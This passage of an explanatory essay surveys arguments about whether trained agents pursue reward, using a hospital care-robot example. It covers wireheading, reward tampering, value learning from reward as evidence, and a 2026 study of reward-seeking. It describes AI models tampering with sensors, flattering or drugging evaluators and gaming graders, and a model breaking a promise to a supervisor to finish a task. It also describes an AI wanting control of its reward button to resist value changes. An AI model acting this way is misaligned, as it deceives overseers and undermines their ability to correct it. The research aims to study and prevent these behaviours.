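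Alex Turner rejects the idea that agents generally pursue the signal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. He doesn't expect training to produce one by default, and his reason is what reward does inside a learner. In a *policy-gradient* method, the agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and each reward adjusts it roughly as follows:

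change in policy = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action just taken more likely

In this formula, reward is only a multiplier. If the care robot fills a jug and gets a pulse, it becomes more likely to fill jugs in similar situations. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The robot never pressed the button itself, so the formula has no term for the pulse it could have got by doing so.

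Turner's own example is a robot that gets a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. While it works, it processes information about rubbish and bins, so the rewards strengthen habits concerned with them. Later it learns that a person's button press causes the rewards. Turner sees no reason for the robot to press the button, because none of its past rewards strengthened thoughts about reward. A robot that wants the rubbish cleared also has a reason not to press it, since it can foresee that pressing would teach it to press again instead of clearing up rubbish.

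A robot might still press the button by accident before it had any such values. Turner advises keeping the button out of its reach until it can understand what pressing does, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but they assume it tries every possible action, which would soon destroy any real agent.

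Turner argues that training selects for everything that correlates with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. Turner is replying to the many people who think that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for agents that get a lot of reward.

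In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner applies this to Yudkowsky's claim. He agrees that a sensory reward is not a ground truth about alignment, but says it doesn't have to be. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is useful because of what it teaches, even though nobody values lifted paws for their own sake. Turner also argues that if nobody knows how to make an agent care about people, nobody knows how to make it care about its sensory data either.

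Turner's argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that a learner will wirehead, but it gives less reason to think that the robot won't come to want the nurse's approval. Her smile also accompanies every pulse, and a robot can easily process information about her smile while it works. By Turner's own reasoning, training selects for pleasing her as strongly as for healing patients. He accepts that rewards might build values nobody wanted and regards that as the main difficulty.

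Cohen argues, in reply to Turner, that an agent that collects reward far better than any person across many unfamiliar tasks must be trying to collect it. He thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading, because evolution is slow and selects only on lives that people actually live. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A computer can train an agent on imagined situations before they occur, so Cohen expects better learning methods to remove behaviour that fails to maximise reward.

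How widely each argument applies depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Cohen's and Yudkowsky's arguments fit an agent that predicts its future reward and picks the plan with the highest prediction. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that any real training process comes close to it. He had written that his essay's main lessons probably apply more widely, but in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world.

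The agent in Byrnes's reward-button plan is an intermediate case, because it judges its plans with its learned value function. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains that training makes this function match the reward function on familiar plans, but the two can differ on an inventive one. If the care robot works like this, its decision when it first thinks of taking the handset depends on whether past pulses led it to value patients or button presses, and neither side's argument settles that in advance. Cohen's argument is strongest if the agent must learn what counts as success in each new task, because it then has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with that observation.

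Even an agent with no interest in reward might want to control the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks there that an AI would probably want this control so that nobody could use the button to change the AI's values. So a designer who accepted Turner's whole argument would still have to guard the button.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Some of the danger comes from how an agent uses its scoring rule, and a different design can remove that part. Suppose the robot contains a function that counts the patients who are well. Ordinary care would leave 9 patients well. The robot could instead rewrite the function to always return 1,000,000 and then neglect the ward, leaving 2 patients well. A robot that predicts the function's future output compares 9 with 1,000,000, so it rewrites the function. A robot that applies its present function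 to both futures compares 9 with 2, so it looks after its patients.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski calls the first robot's temptation the *easy problem of wireheading*. It is solved by what he calls *observation-utility* agents, which judge plans by their present utility function. These agents can be uncertain about what the right function is.

The *hard problem* arises when the function has to refer to what a person wants. If the robot's present function measures how satisfied the nurse is, a plan to drug her into contentment scores highly without the robot having to rewrite anything. Demski also considers *approval-directed* agents, which choose the single action a person would approve of most and don't plan to raise her approval later. Such an agent has no reason to spend a month working on the nurse's mood. But it relies on a learned model of her judgement, which could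 be wrong, and it may struggle to compete with agents that plan ahead.

Everitt's work on corrupted rewards also deals with false signals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which he wrote with others, is about agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. He uses different terms for similar problems, and the terms match up as follows.

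| What the agent interferes with | Demski's term | Everitt's term | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule that computes reward | Easy problem | Reward function tampering | The robot rewrites its rule to give 1 for everything |
| The person whose feedback shapes the reward | Hard problem | Feedback tampering | The robot flatters the nurse |
| The observations that the rule receives | No exact match | Reward function input tampering | The robot shows its camera a film of healthy patients |

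Rewriting the reward rule resembles an experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains to produce reward directly. Cohen thinks an agent that knows its reward function and plans with a world-model won't plan to change that function, because it doesn't need to model the function as something it could change. He expects the trouble to come from the observations instead, as with the camera and the box.

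Demski illustrates the remaining difficulty with the example of teaching a system to build bridges. The trainers show it examples and train a classifier to tell bridge-building from everything else. If the classifier works on camera images, the system can satisfy the classifier by playing a film of a bridge in front of the camera. The trainers can add a television to the negative examples, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the system keeps learning after they stop updating the classifier.

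A better design applies the classifier to the system's world-model instead of to the images. The system learns this model only by predicting what will happen, without any goal. The classifier then picks out the physical situations in the model that count as building a bridge. It can reject even a trick that nobody has thought of, such as a film of a bridge, because the trick involves no physical bridge. If the system later revises its model of physics, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

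But people had to label those examples. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong. The concept "a bridge" matches 990 of the labels, while the unwanted concept, "what humans labelled as a bridge", matches all 1,000. The unwanted concept always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and the two tie only if the labellers make no mistakes.

Adding negative examples doesn't help. Suppose the trainers show the system a cardboard bridge and label it "not a bridge". The unwanted concept, "whatever humans label a bridge", still gives the right answer. To refute it, the trainers would need a case labelled both "bridge" and "not a bridge", and no case can have both labels. Cohen finds a similar obstacle in teaching an agent that a covered camera doesn't count. People might press a second button to cancel any reward the agent got from covering the camera. The agent can then adopt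 the model "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the second button", which fits everything it has observed. Cohen thinks that enough such exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for an agent to consider, and would like researchers to investigate this.

Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds. They could describe a planet with no human observers, where a finished bridge crosses a river, and label it as a bridge. Nobody on that planet has labelled anything, so the concept "what humans labelled as a bridge" would wrongly exclude it. This separates that concept from "bridge", but a third concept, "what the labellers would call a bridge if someone described it to them", would still fit the label. The method also requires the system to explain its world-model in terms people can understand, and Demski doesn't claim to know how to do that.

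### Tests of what trained agents pursue

Early evidence came from small game-playing agents. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The result fits Turner's account well, since the agent had learned to pursue something that only coincided with its reward.

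Cohen discussed a similar example on Hear This Idea and thinks it reveals little about advanced agents, because an agent that could still see its reward would try whichever goal seemed more likely and correct itself if the reward didn't come. In some of these experiments, the agent probably couldn't see its reward during the test. Many deployed systems can't see theirs either, so the mistake could matter in practice even if continued learning would correct it.

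Language models make richer tests possible because they learn from their training text what a grader is. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden aim. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors made by reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those errors, and it exploited the other 5 as well. Learning 47 separate habits wouldn't explain why it exploited the other 5, so the model seems to have learned to seek high scores more generally. Anthropic later built a similar model from an openly available Llama model, and an internal feature related to reinforcement learning became active when this model exploited the errors. These experiments show that a model can acquire such an aim, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

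In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for the same tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it. They define *reward-seeking* as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Simply telling a model what the grader likes doesn't measure this well, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

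They changed the models' beliefs through further training instead. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers feature A of a computer program and the developer prefers feature B. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same task, and the measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses A − how often the second copy uses A

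The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both preferences, 100 percentage points for one that always obeyed the grader, and −100 for one that always obeyed the developer. The contrast matters because documents about feature A could make any model use A more often just by mentioning it.

The main subject was OpenAI's 2025 model o3, at several stages of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities. It had received no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and company leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

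| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the rate fell to 9%. The early model broke its promise much less often after reading either set, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is because all the documents brought honesty to mind.

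On 14 coding tests with harmless features, such as the type of quotation marks, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law, so the models had become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

To check the method, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied it to models with known aims. In their summary for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they report training three models to please users, the grader or the leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on a set of short programming tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap on one coding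 feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A comment on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* raises two doubts: the o3 versions had no safety training, and a model might not take seriously the idea of company leaders with strong views on quotation marks. But the commenter adds that gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training and leaned towards the grader even before anyone taught it to cheat. The second doubt applies less to the promise test, because a company might well want honesty.

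These results complicate Turner's argument without refuting it. His essay covers policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. But he allowed that an agent could come to value reward if it was already thinking about reward when the reward arrived, and he did not analyse models that are first trained on a large body of human text. Such a model may think about graders from early on. He also noted that training on many different tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, since it is useful in all of them. Højmark and colleagues explain the growing gap in much the same way.

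The tests distinguish the grader's preferences from those of the developer or the user. In the ward example, they separate what pleases the nurse from what the hospital wants, but they don't separate her approval from the pulse. A model could follow the grader because it values a high score or because it wants to avoid further training that would change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking.

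Some researchers doubt that such models pursue a grader's approval at all. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 discussion, one contributor complains that Anthropic's Opus models keep trying to look successful even after agreeing that the user dislikes it. The contributor thinks this looks more like "an overpowering urge" than a plan to satisfy a user or even a gullible judge. Another replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cites the belief experiments.

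Two copies of the late version of o3 that differed only in what they had read about the grader showed a 78-point gap, so the model was using its beliefs about the grader to decide what to do, at least in that test. A fixed habit of cheating, such as marking every difficult software test as "skip" without considering who will score the result, would not produce that gap. The same model could have fixed habits elsewhere, since Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that varies with the task.

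Further training may not remove the tendency. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that this grader punishes lies, and behave well as long as it believes such a grader is scoring it. An honest model would behave the same way during that training and get the same rewards.

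## Reward as evidence about a value

In standard reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent has to maximise. Some researchers propose separating these roles, so that the agent treats reward as evidence about what is valuable and pursues whatever that evidence indicates is valuable. The care robot would treat a reward pulse as a doctor treats a thermometer reading. She uses the reading to learn that her patient has a fever, but she doesn't try to cure him by cooling the thermometer.

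An online commenter, paul dfr, calls these the "constitutive" and "evidential" interpretations of the signal. Temporal-difference learning is then the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it.

### Updating on a pulse

A hidden parameter, θ, fixes the target value, so each possible θ gives a different answer to how good a situation is. The agent never observes θ. It starts with a probability for each possibility and treats each reward as an observation that is likelier under some possibilities than others. Bayes' rule gives the update:

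new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability of this reward if θ is true

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected value, averaged over what it still thinks possible.

Suppose the care robot doesn't know whether its patients' wellbeing depends more on independence or on comfort, and assigns a 20% probability to independence. Letting a patient pour her own water is worth 1 if independence matters more and −1 if comfort does. Pouring it for her is worth 0 either way. Letting her pour therefore has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the robot normally pours the water itself.

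One morning the patient pours her own water before the robot reaches her, and a pulse arrives. The nurse would press 95% of the time if independence mattered more and 5% of the time if comfort did. The new probability of independence is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.826

Letting the patient pour is now worth 0.826 − 0.174 ≈ 0.65, and the robot changes its habits.

That afternoon a technician tells the robot that he sent the pulse himself while testing the handset. He would have sent it whichever mattered more, so the probability of the pulse is 1 in both cases:

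(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

The robot is back where it started and resumes pouring the water. Merely suspecting a test would have had a smaller effect. If the robot had known only that there was an even chance of a test that morning, the pulse would have raised the probability of independence to about 32%, too little to change what it does.

The same calculation applies if the robot presses the button itself. It knows the pulse will come, so it learns nothing about patients from the pulse. The temporal-difference formula has no term for where a reward came from, so an ordinary learner would raise the value it assigns to whatever preceded the technician's pulse, and his explanation would not undo the change.

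An agent that doubts its signal also has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, as paul dfr points out. Suppose the robot, still 82.6% confident that independence matters more, could permanently remove the ward's water trolley. Removing it gains 100 if independence matters more and loses 100 if comfort does, so doing it immediately has an expected value of about 65. If the robot instead loses 1 by asking the nurse first, and removes the trolley only if she confirms, the expected value is about 82, provided that her answer is right.

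### Why updating alone does not prevent wireheading

The robot could cancel its update because it knew what had caused the pulse. Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that an agent without this knowledge can wirehead even if it treats reward as evidence. In their model, the agent's sensor may distort an evaluator's honest reward, and the agent updates on the distorted number as though the evaluator had given it.

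One example is a chess-playing agent that can either hold a neutral position or lose, and can also set its sensor to show anything. The agent considers two utility functions.

| Possible utility function | Neutral position | Loss | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (the true one) | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Losing is good | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Suppose the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1. Only the utility function "losing is good" is compatible with a reward of 1 after a loss, so its probability rises to 100%. By that function the loss is worth 1, while the neutral position is worth 0. The agent can foresee this, so it plans to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, in general, every utility function still possible after the update gives the state exactly the reward that the agent observed. The expected utility therefore always equals the reward, and the agent behaves like an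 ordinary reward maximiser.

Their solution, *value reinforcement learning* with a constraint on actions, uses two sets of beliefs. One set, B, predicts the reward that the sensor will show in each state. The other, C, covers the possible utility functions, and so implies what an honest evaluator would give. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that could result and every reward r,

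B(r in s) = C(r in s)

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 breaks this rule, because B makes a reward of 1 certain while C gives it probability 1/3. With the remaining actions, the agent's average belief after the reward equals its belief before, so it can't plan to shift its beliefs towards an easier goal. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

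The agent can still learn under this constraint. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. If a designer instead had the agent pursue its current best guess about utility, its goal would change as it learned, which would give it a reason to avoid learning.

In a small simulation, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with a working sensor. The method's main advantage is that nobody had to list the actions that count as tampering. However, the designers had to supply two states in which the sensor was certain to be accurate, so that the agent could work out C.

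The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but the agent could still break its sensor by accident, or somebody else could break it. The possible utility functions might also include "whatever the sensor shows is good", which fits every reward the agent could observe. Everitt and Hutter suggest that giving this function a low enough starting probability might make it harmless.

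They also consider an agent that knows how each state distorts its reward, as the care robot did after the technician spoke. Such an agent could pursue the undistorted reward directly, which would probably solve the problem, but they fear that in most settings nobody could specify the distortions correctly.

### Learning from someone who wants to teach

Besides using pulses as evidence, the robot could watch the nurse at work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game of that name in which a human and a robot share the same payoff, set by the human's reward function. Only the human knows θ. The robot learns about θ from what she does, but it doesn't adopt her wants as its own. If she reaches for coffee every morning, the robot should want her to have coffee, not want coffee for itself.

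In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially treats every θ as equally likely and knows that the human makes two staples only if θ is below 1/3. If she makes two staples, the robot's average estimate of θ becomes 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting on the average estimate is optimal once the robot can learn nothing more about θ.

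The human can do better than making what she likes best. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1.00. But the robot will respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that assumed she was just making what she liked best would take this as a sign that θ was exactly 0.5.

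Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot inferred the reward function more accurately from routes chosen to teach it than from routes chosen only to collect reward. It did best when it modelled its teacher as fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing, while one that assumes perfect rationality can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best route.

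The game assumes that the human knows θ, but a nurse may be unsure what wellbeing requires. The two players must also choose compatible strategies, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the human's strategy. A robot with the wrong model of its teacher can make serious mistakes. Everitt and colleagues describe a robot that mistakes something its supervisor does in a certain place for a wish to stay there, and so greatly overestimates the place's value.

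### Learning about one's own values

People often don't know their own θ. Someone takes up a career, finds it dull, and concludes that he never really wanted it. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) takes such remarks literally, arguing that people have beliefs about their values and revise those beliefs on evidence. This is more than adapting behaviour, which a system can do without representing anything.

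Facts about the world don't by themselves settle what anyone ought to want, a problem philosophers call the is-ought gap. This raises the question of where evidence about values comes from. It is also unclear what the brain's reward signals are for, since they are not the same thing as a person's values. Wentworth and Lorell answer both questions by proposing that reward signals are the evidence from which people learn what they value.

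In their example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys the taste, so he raises his estimate of its value. He learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers it. Then he hears that they are very healthy. This produces no reward signal, but he already values health, so he raises the estimate again. Later he reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were. That makes the disgust weaker evidence that he disvalues the dish, so he partly reverses the earlier drop. The care robot did the same when the technician spoke, except that it could discount the pulse completely.

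In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx reaches a similar position by criticising two rival accounts of human reward. *Nativism* identifies reward with innate signals from things like rich food, sex and injury. It fits the learning formulas well, but it implies that love and science are only means of getting such signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. People can see something wrong with that life, and with much milder cases such as compulsive scrolling.

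De Font-Reaulx attributes the *goal-based view* to Juechems and Summerfield. On this view, reward is the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. He objects that acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs something to aim at. If that has to be an earlier goal, the explanation never ends. He adds that a wish to prove a theorem works differently from a taste for calories. The regress is less serious if some goals simply appear as a person matures, but then the theory has to explain why those goals count as rewards.

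On his own view, *evidentialism*, the mind pursues a hidden quantity that he calls basic value, and innate signals update its estimates of that quantity. He compares this to vision, in which light on the retina informs the brain about distance, but the brain's representation of distance is not about the retina. Basic value needn't correspond to anything in the world. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and whose psychology makes sense even if nothing is holy.

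Kurt also shows that the view is of little help to a designer. An evidentialist robot would pursue its own basic value, and a designer would still have to make that value the patients' wellbeing. Similarly, a person can use Wentworth and Lorell's bridge to learn what he values, but not whether he should value it.

De Font-Reaulx says that a rational evidentialist agent wouldn't wirehead, because wireheading would only create misleading evidence about its target. The chess agent that fixed its sensor is a counterexample to the simplest version of this claim, since it also used reward as evidence. The claim holds for an agent that recognises a manufactured signal and discounts it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

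### When the signal is systematically wrong

An evidentialist agent doesn't have to calculate with Bayes' rule. De Font-Reaulx points out that ordinary temporal-difference learning will find the right values if the signal is *conditionally unbiased*:

average signal for a given step = basic value of that step

A step here means a situation, an action and its result. The guarantee applies to an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each situation.

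Systematic errors violate this condition. His example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. Suppose an apple is really worth 1 and a toffee is worth −1, but their sweetness gives signals of 0.5 and 1. The agent's estimates settle at 0.5 and 1, so it prefers the toffee, and eating more toffees only makes it more certain.

Reward signals aren't the only evidence about a value. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. That information helps if the agent already has reason to think that calories matter and that sweetness can mislead. A robot that has ruled out the possibility that its nurse overlooks hidden pain will never come to believe it, however many reward pulses it receives.

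Even an agent that considers all possible explanations may be unable to choose between them. Suppose the nurse presses whenever a patient is quiet. She may value quiet and recognise it perfectly, or she may value wellbeing and mistake quiet for it. She would press at the same times in either case, so more presses can't help the agent work out which she values.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour fits a person who always does what best satisfies her wants, a person with exactly opposite wants who always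 does what least satisfies them, and a person who wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and explaining behavior as fixed habits is about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account of human biases is longer. Their argument depends on the programming language used to measure length, and they rely on an informal idea of a reasonable one.

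They conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, because no observation can supply them. The hospital might assume that the nurse judges better after reading a patient's chart. If she stops pressing for quiet patients once she has seen their pain scores, the robot can infer that she valued wellbeing all along. Without the assumption, it could equally infer that the chart had confused her. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

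This also qualifies the claim in Wentworth and Lorell's title that reward bridges the is-ought gap. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as a case of that gap, and rewards can bridge it only for someone who already assumes something about how rewards relate to values.

### Whether the value has changed or only the evidence

If someone edits an agent's reward stream, the agent has to decide whether its value has changed or its evidence has become unreliable. Wentworth and Lorell discuss this problem in a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, using the example of a television showing a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. If the object takes on a new shape and keeps it, the object has changed. If a viewer notices a scratch that was there all along, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. If half the screen turns blue, the television is faulty.

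On one account, values are real in the way that an object in a computer-generated video is real. The object exists only in the video, but it gives a compact description of what the screen shows. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of them compactly describes the rewards their brain receives. Ageing and pregnancy alter those rewards for years, so they count as changes in values. A drug rush is more like the screen turning blue, which interrupts the video without changing the object.

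In the comments, Byrnes objects that many people don't regard a drug's rush as faulty evidence. They say they like the drug and plan to get more. He thinks whether people disown the rush depends on whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, not on a neutral judgement about whether the data is reliable. This is a serious problem for designers, because an agent with an edited reward stream might endorse the edit in the same way.

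Another commenter brings up the rats that came to want salt when their bodies were short of it. Their reward for salt reversed, but they seem to have valued a balanced body throughout. The sequel's test allows for this, because under it a value has not changed if a single value explains the rewards before and after more compactly than two values do.

A third commenter imagines losing all feelings of reward and receiving a device that can program them back in. Most people would try to restore roughly what they had before, so their values would set the rewards rather than the reverse. The reply compares the brain to a messaging service that loses its database and restores it from a temporary copy. The database is still the authority in normal operation, and such restorations are unusual. But a mind that had never had any values would have no reason to prefer one setting to another. The care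 robot's rewards pass through a handset that anyone can pick up, so such events may not be unusual for the robot, and its designers would want a record of the target value outside the reward stream.

The people who supply the evidence can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a hypothetical man, Bob, who despises conspiracy theories. He would ask a recommendation system never to show him any, even if he later came to believe them. If the system shows them anyway and Bob comes to enjoy them, his approval is accurate evidence of what he now wants, but the system has caused the change he asked it to avoid.

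### Learners that steer their own lessons

A learner can also bias what it learns without faking any evidence, by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career the first parent they ask recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they will ask their mother. They will ask her even if doing so reduces their total by 1 whichever career they end up with, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1.

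A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's choices affect which reward function it can expect to end up with. The process is *unriggable* if that expectation is the same whatever the learner does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter. For instance, if the parents always agree, the child's question only reveals what they both think.

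Armstrong and colleagues modeled the child's problem on a small grid. The father is one square away, the mother is two squares away in the other direction, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct. They compared a standard learner, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a counterfactual learner, which aims for the answer the mother would give if it went straight to her.

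| What the learner knows | What the standard learner does | Reward it credits itself with | True reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

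In the second case, the standard learner knows what its parents would say and avoids asking them. Until it asks, its rule treats the two careers as equally likely to be right, so the money counts for 5 instead of 10. A care robot with a similar rule might avoid a nurse it expected to set a harder standard.

An unriggable process is safer because the learner will never choose an option that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn, but the process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program should be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins instead. With or without the reversal, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The program chooses the reversal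 because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

A related trick could get around Everitt and Hutter's constraint. If their agent thought losing was equally likely to be good or bad, a sensor that swapped the two rewards would satisfy the constraint, because each reward would be as probable as before. Their agent couldn't exploit the swap because it acts only once. An agent with more moves might, so their proof may not extend to longer tasks.

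The counterfactual learner shows how to make a process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour, it has an incentive to write its own. Changing the instruction to refer to what the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on removes that incentive, because nothing the agent writes can affect the answer. The robot's instruction could likewise refer to what the nurse would have judged if the robot had never been on the ward.

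Such an instruction conflicts with the wish to correct the robot as it works. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. They would also have to define what counts as a nurse and as a judgement in terms of the robot's own world-model, which raises Harnad's problem of how a system's symbols come to refer to anything.

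## Tying reward to the learner's own concepts

The robot would not need a nurse to press a button if its reward mechanism took its input from the robot's own world-model. It would get a reward for believing that a patient is well, and neglecting a patient would lower its reward even if nobody else noticed. This is hard to build because, as in Byrnes's example of the mouse and the bird, nobody can know in advance which pattern in the world-model will come to represent a patient.

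Human brains seem to solve this problem. If an acquaintance, Rita, makes a political remark that implies her listener is stupid, it hurts at once, although the listener's genes contain nothing about Rita or politics. Byrnes published a possible explanation in 2024 and revised it in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). The explanation combines crude innate senses, learning that connects them to concepts, and control of attention.

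### From a spider to the thought of a spider

Byrnes distinguishes the part of the brain that learns from the steering part, which consists of fixed circuits. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a steering circuit that puts the body on alert in response to small skittering shapes. The circuit also reacts to harmless centipedes, and it can miss a venomous spider that keeps still. By itself it would frighten a person only while a spider was in view, but people also tense up when told that a spider is behind them.

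Byrnes explains this with a *short-term predictor*, a small learning circuit that receives signals from the cortex and predicts whether the innate alarm is about to go off. It learns from its errors:

error = alarm that occurred − alarm the predictor expected

After a few encounters, the predictor has connected the alarm with whatever patterns are active in the cortex when a spider is around, including the pattern for the word "spider". Nobody has to label these patterns. The predictor sends its output back to the steering part, where a strong enough prediction can set off the alarm by itself, so that just thinking of a spider produces fear.

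Ordinary value learning would not have the same lasting effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing a spider gives a reward of −1, and that an unseen spider starts with a value of −0.8 because it is similar to a visible one. If the reward mechanism responds only to visible spiders, an unseen one gives a reward of 0. A learner that corrects half of each error changes the value from −0.8 to −0.4, then to −0.2, and eventually learns to deal with spiders by closing its eyes. But if the predictor makes the thought of the spider produce a reward of −0.8, the error is −0.8 − (−0.8) = 0, and the learner stays wary. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls the predictor's generalization "upstream" of the reward because it happens before the brain computes the reward.

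The predictor could also learn the wrong connection. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor might link the alarm to her instead of the spider. Byrnes suggests that the steering part prevents this by pulling the person's attention to the spider, which ends the daydream, and by letting the predictor learn only while the person is paying attention to what they see. During a daydream, the predictor still produces an output but doesn't update.

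### How another person's feelings could register

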